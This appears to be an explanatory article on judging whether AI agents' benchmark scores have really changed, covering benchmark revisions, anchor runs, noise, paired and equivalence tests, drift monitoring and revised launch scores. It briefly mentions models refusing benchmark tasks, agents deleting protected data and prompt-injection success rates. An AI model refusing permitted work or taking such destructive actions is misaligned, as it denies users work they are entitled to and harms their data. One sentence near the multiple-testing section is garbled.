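In August 2026, Terminal-Bench moved to version 4.0, which has 66 tasks instead of 74. The maintainers removed two tasks that all the latest models solved every time, two that models refused, two with public solutions and two with unresolved faults. Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, reports in its summary *Terminal-Bench 4.0* that they revised another 20, although the maintainers' announcement lists 19. They also gave every task an eight-hour limit and adjusted its memory and processing power. A reviewer at Snorkel AI explains that some agents had been failing only because the old limits were too tight. Version 4.1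 was out by November, with the same 66 tasks and further repairs to the graders.

Removing tasks can raise or lower a score. Suppose an agent solves 37 of 74 tasks, or 50%. Its score falls to 48.6% (35 of 72) if the maintainers remove two tasks it always solves, and rises to 51.4% (37 of 72) if they remove two it always refuses.

Publishers differ in how much they disclose about a revision's effect. In March 2026, Scale AI made Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge for MultiChallenge, its test of long conversations, and revised about 54 tasks. Gupta and Siegel (2026) report in *MultiChallenge Update* that agreement between the judge and human graders improved by more than five percentage points. They do not give any unchanged model's score under both versions, so readers cannot tell how much the revision changed scores. A Gemini model leads the new leaderboard and may well deserve to, but its score under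 the old judge would have helped show whether the new judge favours Gemini models.

Epoch AI publishes numbered, dated notes on its changes. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, version 2.0.0 upgraded the harness, environments and token limits in February 2026. Scores rose significantly, so Epoch AI retested key models and left older results out of its default graph. In the notes on each of the next three versions, Epoch AI says that existing scores should not change. This is a prediction rather than a measurement, but it shows readers which comparisons Epoch AI considers safe.

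METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents work on their own, went further and published old and new estimates side by side. It measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks to its test, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%.

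Most of the new estimates fall within the old margins of error, but together they show a faster trend. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 131 days on the new test, compared with 165 days on the old one. The two trends cover slightly different sets of models, so the change in tasks may not explain the whole difference.

Even the final calculation can change a score. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in the statistical model cut recent AI models' estimated time horizons by up to 20%, although neither the agents nor the tasks had changed.

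### The anchor run

An anchor run measures how much of a change comes from the test. The evaluator runs the old agent, unchanged, on the new test, at about the same time as the new agent. Suppose the scores are:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| **Old agent** | 60 | 63 |
| **New agent** | not run | 66 |

Without the anchor run, the update looks like a six-point gain. But the old agent gained three points just from taking the new test:

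66 − 60 = (66 − 63) + (63 − 60) = 3 points from the agent + 3 points from the test

This assumes that the two effects add, meaning that the new test raises both agents' scores by the same three points. The score missing from the empty cell would show whether that is true. If the new agent scored 63 on the old test, the effects add. If it scored 61, the update added one point on the old test and three on the new one, while the test revision added three points to the old agent's score and five to the new agent's. There would then be no single correct way to divide the change in score between agent and test. The three-point difference between the agents on the new test would still be valid, because it compares them under the same conditions.

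Terminal-Bench gives a real example of a revision that affected agents unequally. The table uses Snorkel AI's figures for versions 3.0 and 4.0.

| Old and new model | Old model on 3.0 | Old model on 4.0 | New model on 4.0 | Points from the test | Points from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 42.7% | 53.9% | 64.8% | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | 34.6% | 37.3% | 49.4% | 2.7 | 12.1 |

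Comparing Opus 5 on version 3.0 with Opus 5.5 on version 4.0 shows a gain of 22.1 points, about half of which came from the test. The same comparison for the GPT models shows a gain of 14.8 points, less than a fifth of which came from the test. Using the change in Opus 5's score between versions to correct the GPT comparison would be a serious mistake, because it would leave a gain of only 3.6 points when the two GPT models differ by 12.1 on the same version.

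These runs are imperfect anchors. Opus 5.5 ran at a higher effort setting than Opus 5, which may explain part of its lead. Snorkel AI lists effort settings only for version 4.0, so the older runs may have used different ones. The scores on 4.0 also have margins of about three points.

The longer time limit may explain some of the unequal effect, because extra time helps most where agents were running out of it. On version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that 68% of failed attempts in Claude Code had run out of time, compared with 18% in Google's Gemini CLI. The best anchor is therefore the old agent in its usual harness. If that is impossible, an agent with similar ability and speed is a better substitute than the cheapest one to run.

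The anchor must also stay unchanged. A pinned snapshot in a saved version of the harness is a reasonable choice, but an open-weight model on the evaluator's own machines is safer because no provider can alter it. The anchor needs as many repeated runs as the agent it is compared with.

An evaluator who needs to update several parts of a test can separate their effects by changing one part at a time. METR did this when it replaced its testing software and its tasks. On the old tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. On the new tasks, the figures were 116 and 119 minutes. The new software seemed to lower o3's time horizon on the old tasks but make almost no difference on the new ones. All four estimates have wide margins of error, but the example shows why a correction measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another.

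### When the old snapshot is gone

Providers retire old snapshots, often before evaluators have finished with them. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. Models used as judges can also become unavailable. The hosting platform cut off Sunkavalli's access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade a second set in English.

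If the old test still works, the evaluator can run the new agent on it without rerunning the old agent. In the invented example, this fills the empty cell. A score of 63 there would mean that the new agent is three points better than the old one on the old test. The method fails if the old judge is also unavailable, or if the tasks depend on websites that have since changed.

If only the grading has changed, evaluators can regrade saved work instead of running the agent again. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* sets out a rule based on version numbers such as 4.1.0. A change in the first number means agents must attempt the affected tasks again, usually because the tasks' environment or instructions have changed. A change in the second means the new grader can mark the files agents left behind. A change in the third means old results still stand. Regrading adds no run-to-run variation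 from the agent and works even for retired models, but evaluators have to save the output before they know they will need it.

Comparing results only on tasks that the revision did not individually repair is less reliable. About 46 of the 74 tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0 carried over to version 4.0 without such repairs, but they still got the new time limit, so an old failure on one of them might have been a success under the new rules.

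Advance notice of a model's retirement gives evaluators time for a proper anchor run. METR ran o1-preview and an early GPT-4 on its new tasks before the two models became unavailable. If the judge is a model, evaluators can use the time to have its old and new versions grade the same work.

Otherwise, the remaining evidence comes from other agents that have not changed. Suppose an evaluator reruns five of them, each from a different company, and all five gain about three points. The companies are unlikely to have secretly improved their models by the same amount at the same time. A change in the test, or in the machines that run it, is a much simpler explanation, and the retired agent would probably have gained about three points too. If four scores stay level and one drops, the evaluator should first suspect the agent whose score dropped, or its provider, although a test revision that affects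 only one harness could produce the same pattern.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this reasoning on Chatbot Arena. Of the 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 seemed to be getting worse. For each model, the researchers estimated the monthly shift using only comparisons between other models, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This correction reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month, removing most of the false decline.

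The same correction would have worked badly for Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Opus 5 gained 11.2 points and GPT-5.6 Sol only 2.7. The correction is more reliable when the unchanged agents' scores change by similar amounts. If they all rose by 2 to 4 points, 3 is a reasonable estimate for the retired agent. If they rose by 3 to 11 points, the evaluator can say that the test became easier, but not how much the retired agent would have gained.

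## How large must a change be before it counts as real?

A change counts as real only if it is clearly larger than the run-to-run variation described earlier. The examples here assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, which Bjarnason and colleagues found to be typical for coding agents.

### The margin on a difference

Suppose an evaluator runs each version once. Both scores contain noise, and the variances add:

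standard deviation of the difference = √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1 points

If an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 4.2 points. If the update had no effect, the two scores would still differ by up to 4.2 points in 95% of such comparisons. A four-point gain based on one run before the update and one after is therefore weak evidence of a real change. The evaluator also has to take the 1.5-point figure from earlier experiments, because a single run gives no information about the spread between runs.

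Suppose the evaluator runs each version five times. The old version averages 62.0% and the new one 64.4%, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

standard error of the difference = √(1.5²/5 + 1.5²/5) = 0.95 points

With two groups of five runs, the multiplier is 2.31 instead of 1.96, so the margin is 2.2 points and the interval for the gain runs from about 0.2 to 4.6 points. The interval excludes zero, so this is evidence of a real improvement, though the improvement could be negligible or close to five points.

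This interval covers only repeat runs on the same tasks. The interval for new tasks is wider. If the change in success rate has a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, a 100-task benchmark gives a standard error of 3 points and an interval of about −4 to 8.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Evaluators can work out the number of runs before they start. They need to choose the smallest change they want to detect (Δ), and they need an estimate of the standard deviation between runs (σ). The number of runs for each version is:

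*n* = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the probability of detecting a change of size Δ if it is real, at 80%. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated these numbers for the lowest, median and highest spreads in their experiments:

| Real change | Runs per version, σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
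| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many runs. With nine runs per version, the test would still miss one in five real two-point changes, and detecting 95% of them takes 15 runs per version. The smallest entries are too low because the formula treats σ as known. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which was a reasonable fit for 11 of the 12 configurations.

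An agent's true score must change by more than the margin of error for the change to be detected reliably. With nine runs per version, the margin is 1.4 points, but if an agent's true score fell by 1.4 points, the measured drop would exceed the margin only about half the time.

Tests with too few runs also exaggerate the changes they find. Suppose an update adds one point and the evaluator runs each version once. Only a difference above 4.2 points counts as significant, so any significant gain the evaluator measures will be at least four times the true one. About 7% of such comparisons will show a significant gain, and almost 1% will show a significant decline.

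Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a lead that almost disappeared with repeated runs. One configuration of an agent initially beat another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.300 on one task. After three runs of each configuration, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the two tied on that task.

### Comparing task by task

When both versions attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare their results task by task. For pass-or-fail tasks, McNemar's test does this by counting only the flips, which are the tasks that only the old version solved (losses) or only the new one solved (gains). If the update left the average unchanged, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain.

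In the earlier example of churn, an agent went from passing 60 of 100 tasks to passing 64, with 12 losses and 16 gains. Twenty-eight coin tosses give a split at least as uneven as 16 to 12 about 57% of the time. This probability is the p-value. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%, so the four-point rise is far from significant.

Pairing results by task matters more on a larger test. Suppose an agent's score on 1,000 tasks falls from 51.5% to 48.5% because it fails 65 tasks it used to pass and passes 35 it used to fail. The table shows what an evaluator would conclude with and without the task-by-task results.

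| Method | Standard error of the difference | p-value for the 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the scores as separate samples | √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 2.2 points | 0.18 |
| Count the flips | √100 / 1,000 = 1.0 point | about 0.004 |

The first method counts differences in task difficulty as noise, even though both versions were tested on the same tasks. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate that this overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2 when 10% of results flip and accuracy is near 50%. Their paired test gave a p-value of 0.00002 for a 0.79-point drop in a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The test could detect drops as small as 0.3 points, but at a 10% flip rate that requires about 30,000 questions, far more than agent benchmarks usually have.

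Pairing results by task does not remove run-to-run variation. On 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs implies that about 112 tasks will flip between pass and fail across two runs of an unchanged agent. Counting flips makes it possible to estimate this noise from only one run of each version.

With several runs of each version, the evaluator should average the results for each task, take the difference between the versions' averages, and calculate the standard error from those differences. Treating every run as a separate task would make the result look more certain than it is. Jarmak had five tasks and three runs of each, which gave five paired observations, not 15. The paired tasks must also be identical. In another of Jarmak's designs, one agent would have received an altered copy of the software project under the same task name, which made the pairing invalid.

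In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026), an engineer at the software company Verne, compares a fixed threshold with a paired test by running Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the same 150 maths problems with nothing changed. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 10 differed by three points or more, so a three-point rule would have raised a false alarm in 22% of comparisons. A paired test raised none. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce about two, but the pairs share runs, so the experiment does not give a precise rate. A comparison using one run of each version could reliably detect only a change of at least 8.15 points. Arnob estimates that five runs would reduce this to 3.6 points, and ten runs on 500 problems to 1.4.

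Since only flips carry information, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing questions that are unlikely to flip. They could cut one benchmark by almost half and keep most of the useful questions. NinjaHawk's LiveNerf project, described in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (2026), went further. It tried 2,336 questions on Claude Opus 5.5, found that about 97% were answered either always correctly or always incorrectly, and kept a panel of 78 borderline ones. Such a panel takes little compute and is sensitive to a general decline, but it can miss an update that breaks something the agent used to do every time, so a few easy tasks are worth keeping.

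### Rare safety failures

The bell-curve formulas are unreliable when failures are rare. If an agent causes no harm in 100 trials, its measured failure rate is zero, but an agent with a true rate of 3% would still get that result about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The usual shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* clean trials. It therefore takes about 300 clean trials to rule out a rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%.

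Comparing two versions is harder. Suppose the old version fails once in 200 trials and the new one fails four times in 200. The rate has quadrupled, but that is based on only five failures. If the risk had not changed, each failure would be equally likely to come from either version, and five coin tosses split 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, in 12 of 32 cases. Fisher's exact test, the exact version of this calculation, gives a p-value of about 0.37. The new version would need eight failures to the old version's one for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

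Four failures in 200 trials are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, so the new version could be no worse than the old one or several times as dangerous. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% with 80% power takes about 2,300 trials per version.

The trials also have to be reasonably independent. Repeating one scenario 300 times gives a good estimate of how often the agent fails in that scenario, but little information about others. Running 30 scenarios ten times each gives more, although less than running 300 different scenarios once each.

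An evaluator shouldn't wait for statistical significance when a failure is severe. One confirmed case of an agent deleting protected data shows that it can happen. The evaluator needs statistics to support the separate claim that the update made such deletions more frequent.

### Showing that safety held

A significance test checks for evidence against the assumption that nothing changed. A lack of such evidence may only mean that the test was too small. An evaluator who wanted to report "no significant change in safety" could almost guarantee that result by running very few trials.

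Non-inferiority tests reverse the burden of proof by requiring evidence that the new version's score has not fallen by more than an acceptable margin, which the evaluator sets in advance. Equivalence tests also require evidence that the score has not risen by more than the margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) bases both tests on the 95% interval for the difference. The new version is non-inferior if the whole interval lies above the negative margin, and equivalent to the old one if the whole interval lies between the negative and positive margins.

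The invented results below are changes in how often an agent refuses harmful requests. The evaluator has decided to accept a fall of up to three points.

| Change and 95% interval, in points | Significant change? | Fall of more than 3 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (−2.7 to 1.7) | No | Yes |
| −1.5 (−5.7 to 2.7) | No | No |
| −1.5 (−2.2 to −0.8) | Yes | Yes |
| −4.5 (−5.5 to −3.5) | Yes | No, the fall is larger |

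"No significant change" would describe both of the first two rows, although the second is compatible with a fall of almost six points. The change in the third row is real but within the accepted limit.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found both situations when it measured how three types of harness affect safety scores. Its margin was two points, the smallest difference the researchers thought could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. They could show equivalence in only four of 12 comparisons. Across all the benchmarks combined, the ReAct harness had a statistically significant effect that was still within the margin. They used 90% intervals, the usual choice for an equivalence test with a 5% error rate, so the 95% recipe is slightly stricter than theirs.

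The result depends heavily on the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, used a margin of ten points. It found that four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but described their scores as practically equivalent because the largest gap was 4.8 points. That margin matched the benchmark's difficulty bands but would be far too wide for a safety score.

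Choosing the margin after seeing the results is worse, because almost any result looks equivalent with a wide enough margin. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call tools, tested a seven-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed, and the paper rightly labels the finding exploratory. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin its data support. For the first row of the table, an evaluator could report that the data rule out a fall of more than 2.7 points and let readers decide whether that is good enough.

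Equivalence tests are practical for ordinary scores. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and no real change, ten runs per version give an 80% chance of showing equivalence within two points, and seven are enough to show only that the new version is not two points worse (non-inferiority). If the new version is really one point worse, showing non-inferiority takes about 28 runs per version. Rare failures require many more trials. When both versions fail 1% of the time, showing that the rate has not risen by one percentage point takes about 1,200 trials of each version.

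Companies also make equivalence claims without testing them. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 17 claims such as "negligible degradation" for models compressed to run more cheaply. It argues that such claims need a declared margin, a test and a large enough sample. The same standard should apply when a provider says an update has no effect on safety.

Grading is often the main cost of such tests. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a procedure that certifies "no regression" with fewer labels by concentrating on cases where the two versions disagree. It raised no false alarms in 2,406 test streams where the new version was no worse. In language-model tests, it detected more than 90% of the regressions it was designed to catch. The models in those tests had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the procedure's performance on agents is unknown.

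### Many tests at once

If nothing has changed between two versions, an evaluator who compares them on 20 unrelated benchmarks at the 5% significance level still has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. An evaluator who then reported only the benchmark that moved would be presenting noise as a finding.

Holm's correction limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. This makes the test less sensitive, so it can miss a change spread over many measures.

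*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested gpt-4.1 twice, a year apart, on whether its responses to business pitches depended on the founder's apparent background. None of the nine comparisons showed a significant change after Holm's correction. A joint test of all nine gave a p-value of 0.005, so at least one had probably changed, but the data were not enough to identify which. Equivalence tests ruled out a change of 0.2 standard deviations for five of the nine. For the other four, the tests established neither a change nor stability.

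Another approach is to measure false alarms directly. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) calibrated a seven-metric release check by splitting data from an unchanged system into halves, so that any difference between the halves was noise. On data held back for testing, the seven metrics together raised a false alarm 4.5% of the time, against a target of 5%. Any evaluator with enough repeated runs could use this method. It doesn't assume that the noise follows a bell curve, and it accounts for metrics that tend to move together.

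For safety tests, I would be a dangerous rule to discard every result that fails the correction.

### Repeated checks

Testing every week creates the same problem over time. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test and independent weekly data, an unchanged agent has a 93% chance of triggering at least one alarm in a year. Retesting all the data collected so far inflates the false-alarm rate less, but ten such tests still raise it from 5% to about 19%. *Who Drifted* (2026) ran a repeated-testing procedure on streams of scores in which nothing changed, and the procedure raised an alarm on 75% of them.

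Some tests remain valid however often the evaluator checks the results. In one method, which *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) builds on, the evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and, at each flip, bets 20% of the current total that the flip is a loss for the new version. A loss multiplies the total by 1.2 and a gain multiplies it by 0.8. If losses and gains are equally likely, the bets are fair, and the chance that the total ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every task and stop as soon as the total reaches $20.

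In the example with 65 losses and 35 gains, the total ends at 1.2⁶⁵ × 0.8³⁵, or about $57. That is strong evidence of a decline, and the evaluator could have stopped earlier. The method suits continuous monitoring, but for a one-off comparison after an announced update, a test with the number of runs fixed in advance is more efficient because it usually needs less data.

### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to notice when a process drifts. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes three that also suit AI systems. A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a single result falls outside fixed limits, often three standard deviations from the usual average. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart tracks an average in which recent results count most. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small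 shortfalls until they become too large to ignore:

new sum = max(0, old sum + baseline − today's score − allowance)

Suppose the baseline is 60%, the allowance is 0.75 points, and an alarm is triggered when the sum exceeds 6. An agent scores 58%, 59%, 57.5%, 58% and 57.5% on five successive days. The sum grows to 1.25, 1.5, 3.25, 4.5 and 6.25, which triggers the alarm on the fifth day. A Shewhart chart with its limit at 55.5% would not have triggered an alarm on any of those days.

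When the standard deviation is 1.5 points, this CUSUM chart takes about eight days on average to detect a 1.5-point drop, compared with 44 days for the Shewhart chart. It also gives more false alarms, about one every 11 months instead of one every two years. Shewhart charts are better suited to sudden, large drops.

Evaluators usually set the alarm level by this average time between false alarms. Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2018), in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection*, warn that the average is not always enough. Even if false alarms average one every 11 months, the chance of one in the first month is roughly 8%. Running many charts at once produces more false alarms, and *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* points out that staff may stop paying attention when alarms are frequent.

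AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* page describes a public tracker that applies the Page-Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, to 25 models. The test compares each day's median score with the running average of earlier scores. Each model has separate detectors for coding, reasoning and tool use, and none of the 75 detectors had fired as of November 8, 2026. Because the running average falls along with the scores, a slow decline is harder to detect than it would be against a fixed launch baseline.

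### Thresholds in use

Published thresholds differ in size and in how their publishers chose them.

| Publisher | What triggers a reaction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Doubt leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match | Measured effects of memory limits, plus sampling error |
| Nerf Bench | Two consecutive results outside 90% to 110% of launch performance | Fixed percentage of the launch score |
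| NinjaHawk | A change significant at the 99% level over ten days | Set in advance, then tried on deliberate changes |
| AI Stupid Level, daily | Accumulated shortfall above a set level | Tuned on past scores |
| AI Stupid Level, hourly | A 12-point fall with a p-value below 0.01 | Tried on artificial falls added to past data |
| AI Stupid Level, email | A five-point fall in a week | Fixed number of points |

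Anthropic's three-point figure comes from its experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Moderate differences in computing resources moved scores by just under two points, and sampling error, estimated with the simplest formula, adds another one or two. The figure is better suited to comparing two companies' results on a leaderboard than to testing two versions on the same machines, where the resource effect should largely cancel out.

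Nerf Bench, which tracks models after their launch, sets its band as a proportion of the launch score, so the band is narrower for models that start lower. A model that launched at 60% could move six points in either direction without a breach, while one that launched at 20% could move only two. Noise does not shrink that fast as scores fall, so the band will give more false alarms for weak models. For a model that launched at 95%, the upper limit is above 100% and can never be crossed. Requiring two consecutive breaches is a sensible protection against noise. If chance causes a breach 5% of the time, two in a row are expected only 0.25% of the time, provided the tests are independent. However, this requirement delays detection. An agent whose true score has fallen exactly to the limit will breach it in half of all tests, so two consecutive breaches will take six tests on average.

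NinjaHawk's results show why a threshold needs checking against known changes. In two ten-day windows, Opus 5.5's accuracy differed from its launch baseline by +0.7 and −1.5 points, each with a standard error of 1.8. Neither change was significant, but the smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 6.6 points. When NinjaHawk deliberately set the model's reasoning effort to low, accuracy fell by 8.3 points with a standard error of 4.5, which is not significant even at the 95% level, while the number of output tokens fell by 62%. Replacing Opus 5.5 with the older Opus 5 changed accuracy by only 3.8 points, with a standard error of 6.3. These control experiments used fewer samples than the ten-day windows, but NinjaHawk acknowledges that a "no change" result from the tracker cannot rule out a switch between similar models. Token counts may reveal a change in effort sooner than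 accuracy does.

AI Stupid Level's hourly alarm goes off only when a fall is both large and unlikely to be chance, so it ignores small but statistically significant changes as well as large but noisy ones. When its developers inserted a fall from 100 to 50 into past data, the alarm caught it 22 times out of 22, typically within four hours. The result is weak evidence that it would catch much smaller falls, of 12 or 15 points. The daily detector was tuned on past scores, so if real updates caused some of the movement in those scores, the tuning treated that movement as noise and made the detector less sensitive.

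### One threshold for every test?

Readers can apply a single rule, such as "ignore any change smaller than three points", to a published table without access to the individual results. The rule also prevents a publisher from calling a two-point gain progress and a two-point loss noise.

But a three-point rule is too loose for some tests and too strict for others, even among the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues studied. If nothing has changed and each version is run once, the scores will differ by three points or more 0.2% of the time when the standard deviation between runs is 0.7 points, 16% when it is 1.5, and 24% when it is 1.8. With five runs per version, the 16% falls to 0.2%. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) similarly argues, on theoretical grounds, that a system that has to detect changes in its data and adapt to them can't achieve the best possible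 performance with a fixed threshold.

Percentage points are also a poor measure of a change's importance near the ends of the scale. A rise in harmful actions from 0.5% to 3% is only 2.5 points, but it is a sixfold increase in risk. An agent whose success rate falls from 98% to 95% fails two and a half times as often.

Evaluators would do better to standardize how they set a threshold than to use the same threshold for every test. They could agree on a false-alarm rate, a statistical power and a way of measuring noise, then calculate a threshold for each test. For readers who have only two published scores, a three-point difference is still a reasonable warning level on coding benchmarks, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether an agent is safe.

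Statistical tests also cannot show how large a change must be to matter. With enough runs, a 0.2-point decline that few customers would notice becomes statistically significant, while even a ten-point decline may not be significant if there are too few runs. Jarmak recommends writing down, before running the test, the smallest change that would alter the decision, and giving no verdict if the test cannot detect a change of that size. A company choosing between two coding agents might set this threshold at five points, because a smaller gain would not repay the cost of switching. For a safety score, the threshold depends on how much harm each extra failure could do.

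A fixed safety limit applies to the agent's current failure rate, regardless of how much that rate has changed. If a company requires that planted instructions succeed in no more than 5% of attacks, an update that raises the rate from 1% to 3% makes the agent worse but leaves it within the limit. An increase from 4.8% to 5.3% puts the agent over the limit, even though the change may be too small to detect statistically. The evaluator should compare the upper end of the confidence interval with the limit, because a measured rate of 4% from 100 attacks is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%.

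Comparing each version only with the one before it can also let safety decline gradually. If the accepted margin is three points, five successive updates could each lose two points and pass, leaving the agent ten points worse than at launch. A second comparison, with the launch version or a fixed limit, would catch this. Repeated checks against a limit need the same statistical safeguards as any other repeated test. glide-py's statistical software guide, *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, demonstrates one way to provide them. Its example checks a model's rate of invented answers weekly, with people reviewing only 1,000 of 5,000 conversations.

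## When is a result provisional, and how should it be reported?

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, in a blog post that it published shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, took down, and then republished. Several scores had changed by the time most readers could open the post. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that some scores had changed again by the next day.

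| Measure | Model | First version | After the relaunch | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, a hacking test | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

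Astra's maths score stayed at 97.6%, so the lower scores for the other two models briefly made its lead look larger. Other changes made OpenAI's new model look weaker by comparison. Two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a healthcare test, and the higher ExploitBench score made Astra's predecessor look better.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the harness, the run and the exact checkpoint (a saved version of a model). The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform, and that it had taken the post down for unrelated reasons.

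The explanation fits the maths scores fairly well. All the published percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 41. If the test has 41 problems, each is worth 2.4 percentage points, and Fable 5.1 solved 36 problems, then 32, then 34.

It fits the hallucination rates less well. A change of 2.2 points is small on a 100-point scale, but it halves a rate of 4.2%. Both models' rates also fell together and then returned to exactly their old values, which looks more like a switch between two existing sets of results than new random variation. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, complained that OpenAI's system card for Astra does not give the number of questions in this test. The number matters because, at these rates, two independent samples of 500 questions could differ by about 2.1 points by chance, while two samples of 5,000 could differ by only about 0.7.

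Reuel and Hardy also pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that higher scores help its marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He said the checkpoint, settings, harness and grading are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to state what changed in the evaluation whenever they revise a score.

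The ExploitBench revision shows how short such a note could be. OpenAI told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. With that sentence beside the number, a reader would know that neither score was a mistake and that 5.5% was the one to use when choosing a product.

### How accurate are companies' own scores?

Hasty revisions at one launch do not mean that companies' published scores are usually wrong. Epoch AI ran eight developers' best models on GPQA-Diamond, the 198-question science test, and compared its results with the developers' published scores. Mistral had not published one, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that Mistral had endorsed.

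The scores ranged from 2.7 points below Epoch AI's result for Mistral Large to 2.8 points above it for Llama 4 Maverick. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The comparison could have missed modest exaggeration. Epoch AI's results had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a single company's score would have had to be about four to six points off to stand out. The average across all eight scores is more precise. It was 0.7 points above Epoch AI's, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points if the errors are independent, so an average exaggeration of more than about 2.5 points is unlikely.

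This evidence is reassuring, but it covers only one multiple-choice test and models released up to 2025. In agent tests, a company can choose more of the settings, including the harness, the time limit and the effort level. OpenAI, for example, states that the scores in its Astra post are the highest at any effort level.

A score can also be accurate but come from a different model than the one the public can use. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site. LMArena, which runs the site, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, added the publicly available version to the site, and tightened its rules. Maverick's GPQA score did pass Epoch AI's check.

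### What makes a result provisional

A result is provisional if its publisher expects to confirm or revise it. Every score has a margin of error, so calling them all provisional would tell readers nothing. The label is useful when the publisher can name a specific weakness and a way to fix it.

| Reason | What could be wrong | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release checkpoint | Customers may get a different model | A test of the released snapshot |
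| Unstable serving in the first days | Technical errors may count as failures | A rerun once errors are rare |
| Too few runs | Chance may explain the result | A number of runs set in advance |
| Unvalidated grader | The grader may be too strict or too lenient | Human grading of a sample |
| Incomplete tasks | The missing tasks may be unusually hard or easy | The remaining tasks |
| Model due for replacement | The score will soon describe a model nobody can use | A test of the replacement |

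More runs help with only some of these problems. For example, a hundred runs of a pre-release checkpoint give a precise score for that checkpoint, but customers may never use it.

Pre-release testing also biases scores upward if the provider can choose which version to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models, reports that the site let a small group of providers test many variants in private and release only the best performer. If a company tests ten equally good variants, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points above the variants' true level on average.

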